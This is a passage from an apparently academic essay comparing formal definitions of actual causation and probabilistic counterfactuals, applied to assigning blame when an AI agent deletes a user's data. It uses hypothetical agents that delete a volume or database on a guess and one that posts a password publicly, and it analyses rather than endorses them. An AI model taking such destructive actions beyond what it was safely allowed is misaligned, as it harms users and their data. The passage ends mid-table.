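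To describe late preemption, a model needs variables for the hits as well as the shots. The victim dies if either bullet hits. The faster bullet hits if the faster assassin shoots, and the slower bullet hits if the slower assassin shoots and the faster bullet doesn't hit. In this model, the faster shot is not a necessary element of any set that is sufficient for the death, because every sufficient set must include a hit, and a hit is sufficient on its own. Wright therefore also counts an event as a cause if it starts a chain leading to the harm in which each link is a NESS cause of the next. The faster shot caused a hit, which caused the death, while the slower shot started no such chain.

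Allowing chains creates a new problem. Suppose the faster assassin decides not to shoot and the slower one kills the victim. The faster assassin's not shooting is a NESS cause of the faster bullet's not hitting, which is a NESS cause of the slower bullet's hitting, which is a NESS cause of the death. So the assassin who didn't shoot would count as having caused the death.

### Holding the facts fixed

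Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a different kind of definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In this modified version, a cause can be one event or several events together, and it must satisfy three clauses:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. Some change to the candidate would have removed the outcome, with some set of other variables (possibly none) held at the values they actually had.
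3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it satisfies the first two clauses.

The third clause excludes irrelevant events, so if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" does not also count as a cause. If we hold no variables fixed, the second clause is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition.

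Holding facts fixed solves the problem of late preemption. The slower assassin's bullet actually missed. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the faster shot, the victim lives, so the faster shot is a cause. The slower shot is not a cause, because removing it doesn't save the victim, whichever facts we hold fixed. The definition also doesn't count the assassin who held fire as a cause.

Changing one of the simultaneous assassins' shots would not save the victim, but changing both would. The two shots together are therefore the cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern points out that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense.

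The 2001 version was more permissive because it let the modeller set other variables to values they never had. This gave the wrong answer in the case of the loader. A prisoner will die if Ann loads Ben's gun and Ben shoots, or if Carl loads and shoots his own gun. Ann loads Ben's gun, but Ben doesn't shoot. Carl loads and shoots his own gun, and the prisoner dies. The 2001 version counts Ann's loading as a cause of the death, although the gun she loaded never fired, because it lets the modeller suppose that Ben shot and Carl did not. The modified definition does not allow that supposition, so Ann's loading is not a cause.

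### The loader again, and an obedient gang

Beckers recreates the problem by changing the story so that Carl shoots only if Ben does not. If Ann had not loaded Ben's gun and Ben had pulled the trigger, the gun would have been empty, Carl would not have shot, and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved the prisoner, so the modified definition counts Ann's loading and Ben's failure to shoot together as a cause, even though Ann's loaded gun did no more in this version than in the original.

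The modified definition can also leave out people who clearly took part. In an example Beckers repeats, a gang leader orders the members to join in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Any one bullet would have been enough. If the leader had decided otherwise, nobody would have shot, so the leader's decision is a cause by itself. The third clause then excludes the members, because their shots would be a superfluous addition to that decision. The same would happen if an AI agent deleted a database while instructing a second agent to send the same command. Only the first agent's action would be a cause, even if the second agent's command would have been enough to delete the database.

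Beckers's alternative, counterfactual NESS, adds a comparison to Wright's chains. An action is a cause if it is a NESS cause of the outcome along some chain, and if some alternative action would not have been a NESS cause along the same chain or part of it. The action must have affected how the outcome came about, but not necessarily whether it did.

The faster assassin's shot leads to the death through a single hit. Holding fire would have led to the death only through the slower bullet's hit, which is not on that chain, so the shot is a cause. For the assassin who held fire, the chain runs through the faster bullet's failure to hit and then the slower bullet's hit. Shooting would have led to the death along the first part of that chain, so holding fire is not a cause. Ann's loading is not a cause in either version of her story, because it was not part of any sufficient set that held. Each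 gang member's shot is a cause because it was sufficient by itself.

Counterfactual NESS gives the most convincing answers in these examples. This doesn't prove it correct, because someone may still find an example where it fails, as has happened to most earlier definitions. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and settles for showing that a definition is useful.

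### The missing check

The definitions agree about most of the deletion case. The table shows how they treat the developer's omission, with the other causes for comparison.

| Candidate cause of the loss | But-for | NESS | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad credentials, or the agent's deletion | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Missing check, if a check would have caught the deletion | cause | cause | cause | cause |
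| Missing check, if a check would have missed it and K is a variable | not a cause | cause | part of a cause | cause |
| Missing check, if a check would have missed it and K is background | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |

Suppose a check would have missed the deletion, and treat K for now as an ordinary variable. The credentials, the deletion, the failed backup and the missing check together guarantee the loss whatever the value of K. Without the missing check, the other three do not guarantee it, because a working check could have saved the data. The missing check is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, D = 1 and K = 0 are jointly a cause, because saving the data requires changing both D and K.

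If K is part of the background, sufficiency is judged on the assumption that a check would have missed the deletion. The credentials, the deletion and the failed backup then guarantee the loss without the missing check. Under the modified definition, changing D alone makes no difference, and K can no longer be changed with it.

The last two rows of the table describe the same events, so the large difference between them comes only from how K is modelled. If K is background, whether the developer contributed to the loss depends on a fact that nobody can discover, and the probability that it did is 0.9. If K is a variable, the developer contributed whatever that fact is.

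One reason not to treat K as a variable is that it is a matter of chance in the deletion case, and people don't usually count chance conditions among the things to change. But the quality of a real check depends partly on the company that builds it, and a developer that never built a check can't easily argue that its check would have been a bad one. If the developer were responsible for both conditions, it would be like a single assassin who fires two guns and would have a weak defence in saying that either bullet would have been enough. This favours treating K as a variable whenever the developer could have influenced it.

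### When later steps respond to earlier ones

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic examine causal claims in settings where agents respond to earlier actions. They turn a sequence of decisions into a structural causal model by moving all its randomness into background variables. Each agent has an information state, which is the information it bases its decision on at that step, and a policy, which determines its action from that information.

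In their first example, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first opportunity, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

If the assassin had not poisoned the water at the first opportunity, they would have done so at the second, so the first poisoning alone is not a but-for cause of the death. Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the but-for test to sets of actions, and the smallest set that would have had to change to prevent the death contains the assassin's actions at both opportunities. Under this test, *not* poisoning the water at the second opportunity is part of the cause of death.

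This is odd because the action that would need changing at the second opportunity is a poisoning that the assassin never carried out, but would have if the water had been clean. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives a better answer. If the second action is held fixed as it actually was, removing the first poisoning saves the victim, so the first poisoning alone is the cause.

An AI agent that retries failed commands can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent deletes a volume at step 40 and would have deleted it at step 41 if the first command had failed. A but-for analysis of the whole record would count the agent's inaction at step 41 as part of the cause of the loss.

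The second example is a problem for the modified definition. A bodyguard can put an antidote into the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If one holds the poisoned wine fixed and moves the antidote to the wine, the victim lives. The bodyguard's choice of the water is therefore a cause of death under the modified definition.

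Triantafyllou and colleagues reject this because the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. The poison was in the wine only because the antidote was in the water, and the assassin would have adapted to any other choice. They argue that the information that led to each action matters as well as the action itself. Halpern's reading can be defended on the grounds that the wine was poisoned and an antidote in it would have worked, but the same argument would make a defender a cause of every attack in which the attacker could see the defence and go around it. For example, a developer that could guard only one of an agent's two tools would count as a cause of the attack whenever the attacker saw which tool was guarded and used the other.

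### A definition that tracks information

The paper uses these examples to derive two properties that a definition should have. Both refer to a witness, the alternative course of events used to show that something was a cause. A witness includes any contingency, meaning any other actions set to particular values when testing the cause.

Under *counterfactual eligibility*, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent that took it would have had the same information in the witness. The poisoner's inaction at the second opportunity fails this condition because, in the witness, the assassin would have found clean water.

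*Actual cause–witness minimality* extends Halpern's third clause to the contingency. The cause and contingency combined must not contain a smaller set that also supplies a cause and its contingency. The bodyguard's choice violates this requirement because showing that it was a cause requires the assassin's action as a contingency, and the assassin's action was already a cause by itself.

The new definition starts with a minimal set of actions that would have had to change together to avoid the outcome. An action in this set belongs to the cause if its agent would still have had the same information when it acted, and to the contingency otherwise. In the first example, the first poisoning is the cause and the later inaction is the contingency. In the second, changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim, so that action is the only cause.

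In the deletion case, this definition treats the user and the agent as the other definitions do. It also settles how to treat K, because the framework treats chance as part of the background and allows only actions to be causes. The developer's omission is therefore a cause exactly when a check would have caught the deletion. The paper does not argue for this consequence, which follows from how it represents randomness.

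The definition has another drawback when an agent remembers its own actions. Suppose an agent posts the same password in two public channels, and a thief would have found either post. Preventing the theft requires changing both posts. But if the agent had not made the first post, it would have had different information when it made the second. The definition therefore treats the second post as a contingency and only the first as a cause. That seems wrong, since either post was enough for the theft. NESS counts both posts as causes, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts both as parts of a single cause. Language-model agents often work with a record of their earlier steps in view, so such cases would not be rare.

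### The Goofspiel experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues used the card game Goofspiel to test how often the older definitions violate the two properties. In their version, there are two teams of two players, and each player holds cards numbered from 1 to N. In every round, the players see a prize card and each bid one card. The team with the higher total bid wins the value of the prize. The researchers treated one team as the agents under investigation and the other as part of the environment, then looked for the actions that had caused the agents not to win.

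The outcome of even a short game can have a complicated explanation. In one five-round game, the prizes appeared in descending order, every player bid the card that matched the prize, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Under the new definition, this draw had 19 combinations of a cause and a witness. One cause was the first agent's opening bid of 5. If that agent had bid 1 or 2, the rest of the game would have gone differently and the agents would have won by a point.

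The main comparison covered 50 games for each value of N from 4 to 8. With N = 6, the two agents took 12 actions in total. Judged by counterfactual eligibility, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly placed at least two actions in a cause in at least half of these games, and the but-for definition wrongly placed at least three. The modified definition also produced at least four causes that violated minimality in most games, a property the but-for definition always satisfies.

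The researchers then corrected the violations and recalculated each agent's degree of responsibility using several methods that build on causes. The total changes of 50% to 112% mentioned earlier come from the games where the corrections mattered most, so they show the effect at its largest rather than its typical size. The effect also depended on which property was violated. Correcting the minimality violations changed the result of Chockler and Halpern's degree measure in only one of the 250 games, but that measure was the most sensitive to violations of counterfactual eligibility.

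The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters in ordinary play, not only in stories designed to make definitions fail. It isn't independent evidence that the new definition is better, because it counts errors using the properties that definition was designed to satisfy. The search also covered only combinations of at most four actions, and it relied on complete knowledge of the players' policies and the background chance. Investigators of a real AI agent would know neither, and would have far more than 12 actions to examine. Halpern proves that even with a fully known model, deciding whether a single event was a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly.

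### Choosing the variables

The decision about K illustrates a more general objection, that causal verdicts depend on how the modeller describes the situation. The objection is stronger if we add variables to the deletion case without changing any of the original relationships. Assume again that a check would have missed the deletion.

Suppose an investigator adds a variable R, which equals 1 if a check ran and missed the deletion and 0 otherwise. The loss then requires, besides the other conditions, that there was no check or that R = 1. No check actually ran, so R = 0. If we hold R at 0 but suppose the developer had included the check, the data survive. The missing check is therefore a complete cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, whereas it was only part of one before R was added.

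The developer's lawyer could instead add a variable Q for "there was no check, and a check would have caught the deletion". In this model, the loss requires that the deletion was undetectable or that Q = 1. In the actual events, the deletion was undetectable and Q = 0, so the undetectability is a complete cause and the missing check is not part of one. NESS and counterfactual NESS also count the missing check as a cause in the investigator's model but not in the lawyer's.

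Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, discusses several puzzles of this kind and argues that they arise because the original model was too simple. The same equation can fit two stories about how an outcome came about, and people judge causation differently in each. Adding variables for the mechanism makes clear which story the modeller means. Halpern sees it as an advantage that causal claims are relative to a model, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. He notes that informal and legal disputes are often about this.

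This reply is persuasive when the facts favour one of the stories. With the assassins, examining the body can show which bullet hit. The reply is less helpful for the missing check, because both models fit every fact in the record. The investigator's variable has one advantage, which is that a log could record a check that ran and missed, whereas Q already contains a claim about what would have happened. But Halpern accepts variables with no physical counterpart if they help to structure the story, so his approach doesn't rule out the lawyer's model.

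*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) offers more practical guidance. There is strong reason to accept a model if its verdict stops changing as the modeller adds variables. A new variable is likely to matter only if it changes the shape of the causal network, for example by creating a new path from a candidate cause to the outcome. Inserting an extra step between the delete command and the disappearance of the volume would not normally change the verdict. Both R and Q create new paths, so they correctly count as variables that need a justification under this guidance, but we cannot use it to choose between them.

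However, Halpern proves that under the 2005 definition, an event can alternate endlessly between being a cause and not being one as variables are added, even when all the relationships among the old variables are preserved. He also shows that this cannot happen under suitable assumptions about which courses of events are normal. An added variable can then turn a cause into a non-cause, but no further addition can turn it back.

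The problem is smaller when the variables are fixed in advance. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes an IBM tool for engineers who check hardware designs. When a design violates its formal specification, the tool displays a record of the circuit's signals and marks the causes of the violation with red dots. The signals are the variables, and the specification determines what counts as a failure. An AI agent told to repair a test system has no comparable specification, so whoever investigates the loss has to choose the variables.

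### What counts as normal

Even with an agreed set of variables, the equations may not be enough to identify causes. In another poisoning story, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The antidote and the absence of poison were each enough for survival, just as each assassin's bullet was enough for death. The equations for the two cases have the same form, but most people would call each shot a cause of death and would not call the antidote a cause of survival. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes from such cases that causation involves more than structural equations.

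His solution, which he later developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, is to rank courses of events by how normal they are and count a witness only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The witness for the antidote has an assassin poisoning the coffee and a bodyguard doing nothing. It is not at least as normal as the actual events, so it doesn't count. The witness for the simultaneous shots does count, because it only requires imagining that nobody shot anyone.

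Whether a developer's omitting a check on deletions counts as a cause of the harm can depend on what the industry usually does. If agents normally have a check and it normally works, the course of events with a working check is more normal than the actual one, and the omission counts as a cause. If hardly any developers include a check and "normal" means usual, the course of events with a working check is less normal, and the omission stops being a cause, even if a check would certainly have saved the data. A bad practice would then be excused because it was common. Preventing this requires "normal" to include what developers ought to do, but then the definition of causation depends on a judgement about fault, which was supposed to come after it.

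Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest a milder use of normality that grades causes without excluding any. Halpern gives the example of Jack and Jill, who did not vote in a district that the Republican candidate won easily. Jack normally votes Republican and Jill normally votes Democrat. Under the 2005 definition, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory, because a Democratic vote from either would have been decisive if enough other votes had changed. But such a vote would have been much more normal for Jill, so her abstention is the better cause. In the deletion case, grading would still count a common omission as a cause but rank it below the agent's guess, since agents with broad credentials stop or proceed safely 98% of the time.

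Considering normality does not fix the modified definition in the bodyguard example, where the assassin watches and adapts. Because the assassin can see where the antidote is and wants the victim dead, it would be abnormal for the poison and the antidote to end up in the same drink. Yet the victim survives only if that happens. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that, with this normality ranking, nothing counts as a cause of the death under any of the Halpern–Pearl definitions, not even the assassin's poisoning of the wine.

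## What would have happened otherwise, when chance is involved

An investigator who claims that a missing check caused a loss has to work out what would have happened with the check in place. A structural causal model gives an exact answer once every background variable has a value. Investigators usually have only probabilities, and even a complete and correct set of probabilities may not determine the answer.

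### Two models with the same frequencies

Suppose an agent can repair a damaged storage volume with a fast command or a slow one, and each command ruins the volume half the time. A volume can go through only one repair. The agent chose the fast command and ruined the volume. Two models could explain why half the repairs fail:

| Model | Half of all volumes | The other half | If the agent had chosen the slow command |
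|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile volumes | either command ruins them | neither command ruins them | it would still have ruined this volume |
| Two formats | only the fast command ruins them | only the slow command ruins them | it would have repaired this volume |

Both models predict that each command will ruin half the volumes. But the agent's choice affected this volume's outcome only in the second model. Engineers can't find out which model is correct by testing more volumes or assigning the commands differently, because no volume ever undergoes both repairs. Statisticians call such a counterfactual non-identifiable. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives an equally small example with two prompts and two outputs. The probability that the other prompt would have changed the output is 1 in one model and 0 in the other.

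Engineers could still inspect some volumes to see whether they come in two formats. But if the failures are purely random, there is no such difference to find, and the engineers can only add an assumption or accept a range of answers.

### Moving chance into noise variables

Researchers often describe an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, and the agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of it. The agent updates its information and acts, and the state then changes with probabilities that depend on the action. In the structural causal model from *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the background variables are random noise, and each equation has its own noise variable:

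- The new state depends on the previous state, the previous actions and noise.
- The observation depends on the state and noise.
- The agent's information depends on its previous information, its last action, the new observation and noise.
- The action depends on the agent's information and noise.

Computing a counterfactual from these equations takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. One infers from the record what the noise could have been, changes the action in question, and solves the equations again with the same noise.

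In the deletion case, let each noise variable be a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with broad credentials deletes on a guess if its number is below 0.02, the backup fails if its number is below 0.5, and a check would catch the deletion if its number is below 0.9. We know from the record that the first number was below 0.02 and the second was below 0.5. We know nothing about the third, because no check ran. If we add a check and keep the noise the same, the agent deletes the volume again and the backup fails again, but the data survive with probability 0.9.

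On a new task with a check, the agent would probably not delete anything, and the risk of loss would be only 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001. That figure is a forecast, so it is not the answer to the question about the loss that occurred.

Even with the same noise, the agent might act differently in the counterfactual, because its actions also depend on its information. An agent that could see there was a check might delete more freely, and the model would have to include that effect.

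Often the record is compatible with many values of the noise. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* samples possible values, calculates each party's degree of responsibility under each one, and averages the results. In its experiments with card games, this method could give the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power, because the record sometimes contained too little information about the noise.

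### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

The form of the equations matters too. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show this with a process that can end in four states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the actual action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

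One way to model this is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each state, with lengths equal to the states' probabilities. A random number then determines the state by which segment it falls in. Suppose the process ended in state 2. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same number would have led to state 3 under the alternative action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to state 4. The order doesn't affect how often each state occurs under either action, so no data can show which order is right.

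The first of these answers is also strange, because the alternative action leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged and lowers that of state 3. It is hard to see why that would have moved the process from 2 to 3. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with an assumption they call counterfactual stability, under which an outcome can change from i to j only if the alternative multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. In the example, the factors are 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the process would either have stayed in state 2 or moved to state 4.

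The Gumbel-max model has this property by construction. For every possible outcome, it draws a separate noise value g from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and adds it to the logarithm of that outcome's probability p. The outcome with the highest total, log p + g, occurs. The shape of the Gumbel distribution ensures that each outcome occurs with probability p. To compute a counterfactual, one keeps the noise values and substitutes the new probabilities. A different outcome can then occur only if its probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the actual outcome's.

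The model gives a definite answer for any process with a finite number of outcomes, and a computer can easily sample that answer. The Goofspiel experiment relied on the model for this reason. But Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data could distinguish it from other models with the same probabilities, and some of those models also satisfy counterfactual stability.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example in which the answer depends on the assumptions. A process moved to state 1, when it could also have moved to state 0 or state 2. Under the alternative, state 1 was impossible, state 0 had a probability of 0.4 and state 2 had 0.6. Without any assumptions, the probability that the process would have moved to state 2 on this occasion could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the Gumbel-max model, it is 0.65. Lally and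 colleagues object that it should not be above 0.6, because state 2 was possible in the actual events and did not occur. With this as a further assumption, the probability is exactly 0.6.

Their assumption is reasonable but can't be tested either. When someone's liability is at stake, it seems better to report the full range and to state the assumption behind any narrower figure.

In practice, the probabilities are also estimates. The best estimate might imply that a different dose would have saved a sepsis patient, while other estimates that fit the data imply that it would not have. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good enough outcome under all plausible probabilities and causal models.

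A model that leaves something out can be wrong by much more than sampling error. Oberst and Sontag deliberately built such a model from the records of 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, leaving out glucose levels and diabetes status. About 10% of the patients had died but, by the model's estimate, would most likely have lived under a new treatment policy. The new policy was actually worse than the one that had produced the records. In one such case, it would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag recommend using counterfactuals to select cases for an expert to examine, which is a more modest use than deciding who was responsible.

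### When the agent is a language model

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats each draw as a Gumbel-max choice, which adds separate random noise to every token's log-probability at every position and picks the token with the highest total. Reusing that noise with a changed model produces the text that model would have written if chance had played out the same way. The same method works for a changed prompt, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses it to rewrite student work for a different score while keeping it similar to the original.

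An agent also acts on an environment, whose noise nobody has stored. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study an agent that configures a mobile phone network and reports the results. They store the language model's noise, use a neural network to infer the environment's noise from what happened, and run a changed request through a simulator. In 100 tests, another language model judged which method's report was closest to the "true" counterfactual report. It chose theirs in 92 cases and a plain rerun on the real system (an emulator in these tests) in the other 8.

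Farzaneh and colleagues produced the "true" report by rerunning the system with the same random seed. Their test therefore shows only that their method recovers the noise well, not that holding the noise fixed is the right way to understand the question.

Beckers thinks that a model given a different prompt would usually have made a new random draw, because designers intend the draw to be random. Running the model again therefore shows what it might have written. The actual random numbers come from details such as the time of day, which are irrelevant to the question. Beckers also points out that counterfactual stability is a strong assumption. If a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability whatever the prompt, stability implies that it would certainly have picked the same number after a different prompt, while the chance of that in a new draw is one in 1,000.

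The same omission can matter much more on one view than on the other. Suppose a user left out an instruction to ask first, which would have cut the rate at which agents delete on a guess from 2% to 1%. Suppose also that the agent's decision is a single draw between deleting and stopping.

- With a new draw, the instruction would have prevented the deletion with probability 0.99.
- With the noise fixed, the agent's number was somewhere below 0.02 and would have had to be below 0.01 for it to delete anyway. The instruction would have prevented the deletion with probability 0.5.

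Suppose the user had instead left out a comma that has no effect on the deletion rate. With the comma included, a new draw would still have avoided the deletion 98% of the time, so the missing comma looks almost as important as the missing instruction. With the noise fixed, including the comma would have changed nothing. The second answer is clearly better for attributing responsibility. Beckers may well be right about what would have happened, but then the fact that things would probably have gone differently is too weak a reason to hold anyone responsible, and one also has to ask whether the omission raised the rate. Beckers allows stability as an optional restriction that suits some purposes, and attributing responsibility seems to be one of them.

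Fixed noise is harder to interpret over a long trajectory because the runs being compared can diverge. In an experiment with web agents, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed an agent's first choice from its options and reran the agent. From the next step on, the agent chose the same action in both runs only about a quarter of the time. Once two runs are on different web pages, the noise stored for the 500th token of one has no meaningful connection to the 500th token of the other. Beckers also argues, in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), that some chancy systems cannot be extended into any realistic deterministic model. In those cases, noise variables are a device for calculation and don't represent hidden facts.

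### The probability of necessity

Pearl's probability of necessity applies these ideas to a single cause and a single outcome. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, set out the bounds that Jin Tian and Pearl derived for it. Let p₁ be the chance of harm with the cause and p₀ the chance without it, and assume that nothing else influences both the cause and the harm. Then the probability of necessity, PN, lies between these limits:

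(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ (1 − p₀) / p₁

If the lower limit is negative, it becomes 0, and if the upper limit is above 1, it becomes 1.

When the user and the agent are both careless, p₁ is 0.5 and p₀ is 0.05 for the missing check. The lower limit is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. The upper limit comes to 1.9, so it is capped at 1. Based on the probabilities alone, the chance that a check would have saved the data is therefore between 0.9 and 1.

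Suppose that of 1,000 such tasks, 500 end in a loss without a check and 50 do with one. If those 50 would also have ended in a loss without the check, the check prevents 450 of the 500 losses, or 0.9 of them. But the 50 could instead be tasks that would have gone well without the check, in which case it prevents all 500 losses and causes 50 new ones. This could happen if, for example, waiting for confirmation gave a nightly job time to overwrite the last good backup.

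If we assume that a check never causes a loss that would not otherwise have happened, we exclude this possibility, and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.9. This assumption, called monotonicity, follows from the equations in the deletion case, but somebody would have to defend it for a real check. Watson and Beckers propose a weaker version, in which adding the check never raises the *chance* of a loss, whatever the hidden circumstances. Their formula then gives a probability of necessity between 0.9 and about 0.991.

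For both the user's credentials and the agent's deletion, p₀ is 0 and the probability of necessity is 1 each. The three figures add up to 2.9, so they cannot be shares of a total.

Watson and Beckers also give a rule for models in which chance is irreducible. If there are no hidden causes, the probability of necessity is the chance of avoiding the harm without the cause, 1 − p₀. For the missing check, this would be 0.95, because the rule in effect runs the failed backup again, and it might work this time. Leaving out the user's and the agent's choices as well would raise the answer to 0.9995, the same problem as with the missing comma. But Watson and Beckers restrict the rule to models that include every cause of the outcome. When the model includes the backup's failure, the answer returns to 0.9.

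All these figures assume that the check's success rate is known. If the developer had estimated it from 100 trial deletions and the check had caught 90 of them, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.83 to 0.94. The lower limit on the probability of necessity would be just as uncertain.

### Raising the chance of a loss and causing it

Leaving out the check raised the chance of a loss in every task where the user and the agent were careless. But if monotonicity holds, the check would have prevented only nine out of ten of the losses that followed. Streit's principle depends only on whether a safer option existed, so it gives the same result for all of these losses. A but-for test would clear the developer of the remaining one in ten, but nobody can tell which losses those are.

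An action can also cause a loss that it made less likely. If waiting for confirmation allowed a job to overwrite the only good backup, the confirmation check caused that loss, even though adding it was the safer choice. The developer who added the check could then have caused harm without doing anything wrong.

The change in risk is what matters when predicting harm or choosing a design. But a customer who wants compensation for a particular loss usually has to prove causation, and courts have developed several ways to assess it using probabilities.

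### How courts turn probabilities into verdicts

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm. A probability of necessity of 0.9 meets this standard, so the developer would be liable for the whole loss if leaving out the check was a breach of duty.

Courts often have to rely on studies of groups, and some ask whether the defendant's conduct at least doubled the risk. They use this threshold because the lower limit above, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, is more than one half when p₁ is more than twice p₀. In 1995, a US federal appeals court applied this test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, in which families claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The missing check multiplied the risk by ten, which is well above the threshold.

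However, an omission that less than doubles the risk may still be more likely than not to have caused the harm. Suppose the best available check would have caught only 40% of deletions, so that p₀ is 0.3. Omitting the check multiplies the risk by about 1.7, and the probability of necessity is between 0.4 and 1. It is exactly 0.4 only with monotonicity. A claimant who cannot show a doubled risk has failed to prove causation, even if the omission probably did cause the harm.

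Some courts instead award compensation in proportion to probability. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court of Massachusetts upheld an award against a doctor who had failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the negligence, so he would probably have died even with a correct diagnosis. It valued the full damages for his death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125, for the lost chance. The court limited its decision to medical malpractice, so the ruling does not cover lost data.

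The court's general formula multiplies the full damages by the fall in the chance of survival. For the missing check, that chance fell from 0.95 to 0.5, which gives 45% of the damages, half the probability of necessity. The harm has already happened, which makes it more likely that the fault mattered, but the formula doesn't account for this. The table compares the rules over 1,000 careless tasks without a check, of which 500 end in a loss. It assumes monotonicity and counts each loss as one unit of damages.

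| | Check would have caught 90% | Check would have caught 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the check would have prevented | 450 | 200 |
| Paid if causation must be more likely than not | 500 | 0 |
| Paid in proportion to the probability of necessity | 450 | 200 |
| Paid in proportion to the fall in the chance of survival | 225 | 100 |

Only payment in proportion to the probability of necessity makes the developer's total bill match the harm it caused. This also gives developers the right financial incentive to add even a mediocre check, whereas the usual standard gives them none if the check would catch fewer than half of all deletions. But no individual customer receives the correct amount. With the better check, the 450 customers whose data it would have saved each receive 90% of their loss, and the other 50 each receive 90% of a loss that the developer did not cause.

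## What a party knew and intended: from causing to blame

A developer can cause a loss, and even owe compensation for it, without deserving blame. For example, a developer might add a confirmation check that seems the safer choice but leads to the loss of a backup. Theories of moral responsibility account for such cases with an epistemic condition, under which a party is responsible only if it knew, believed or should have known that its action risked the outcome.

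### Three versions of the condition

Awareness of some risk is too weak a test, because even a careful developer knows that its check will sometimes fail. Formal versions of the condition therefore compare what the party did with what else it could have done, using probabilities from before the action. They disagree about which probability the party should have kept low:

- Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, look at the probability of the outcome.
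- Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, look at the probability that the party's own action causes the outcome, with the NESS test as their definition of a cause.
- Beckers puts the probability of the outcome first. Only if two actions make the outcome equally likely does it matter which is less likely to cause it. (His definition of a cause is counterfactual NESS.)

In the deletion case, all three versions agree. By stopping, the agent would have removed both the chance of a loss and its own chance of causing one. The user would have done the same by granting only narrow credentials, and the developer would have lowered both chances by adding a check. The versions disagree only when a party can lower one chance without lowering the other.

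*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives an earlier version of Braham and van Hees's condition, which counts situations instead of using probabilities. A strategy's "avoidance potential" is the number of feasible combinations of other people's choices in which the strategy does not cause the outcome. A party is responsible if it caused the outcome and had a reasonable alternative with a higher avoidance potential. The paper assumes that everyone knows what each combination of choices leads to and is unsure only about what the others will choose. This version of the condition therefore cannot describe an agent that does not know what a storage volume holds.

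### The bombing and the firing squad

Beckers tests the conditions on a bomb with two switches and three detonators. Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on, detonator 2 works if only switch 2 is on, and detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on. The bomb therefore explodes if either switch is on. Assassin 2, who controls switch 2, reasonably believes there is a 0.6 chance that Assassin 1 will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which makes the explosion certain. Assassin 1 leaves switch 1 off, and detonator 2 sets off the bomb.

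| | Switch 1 on (0.6) | Switch 1 off (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
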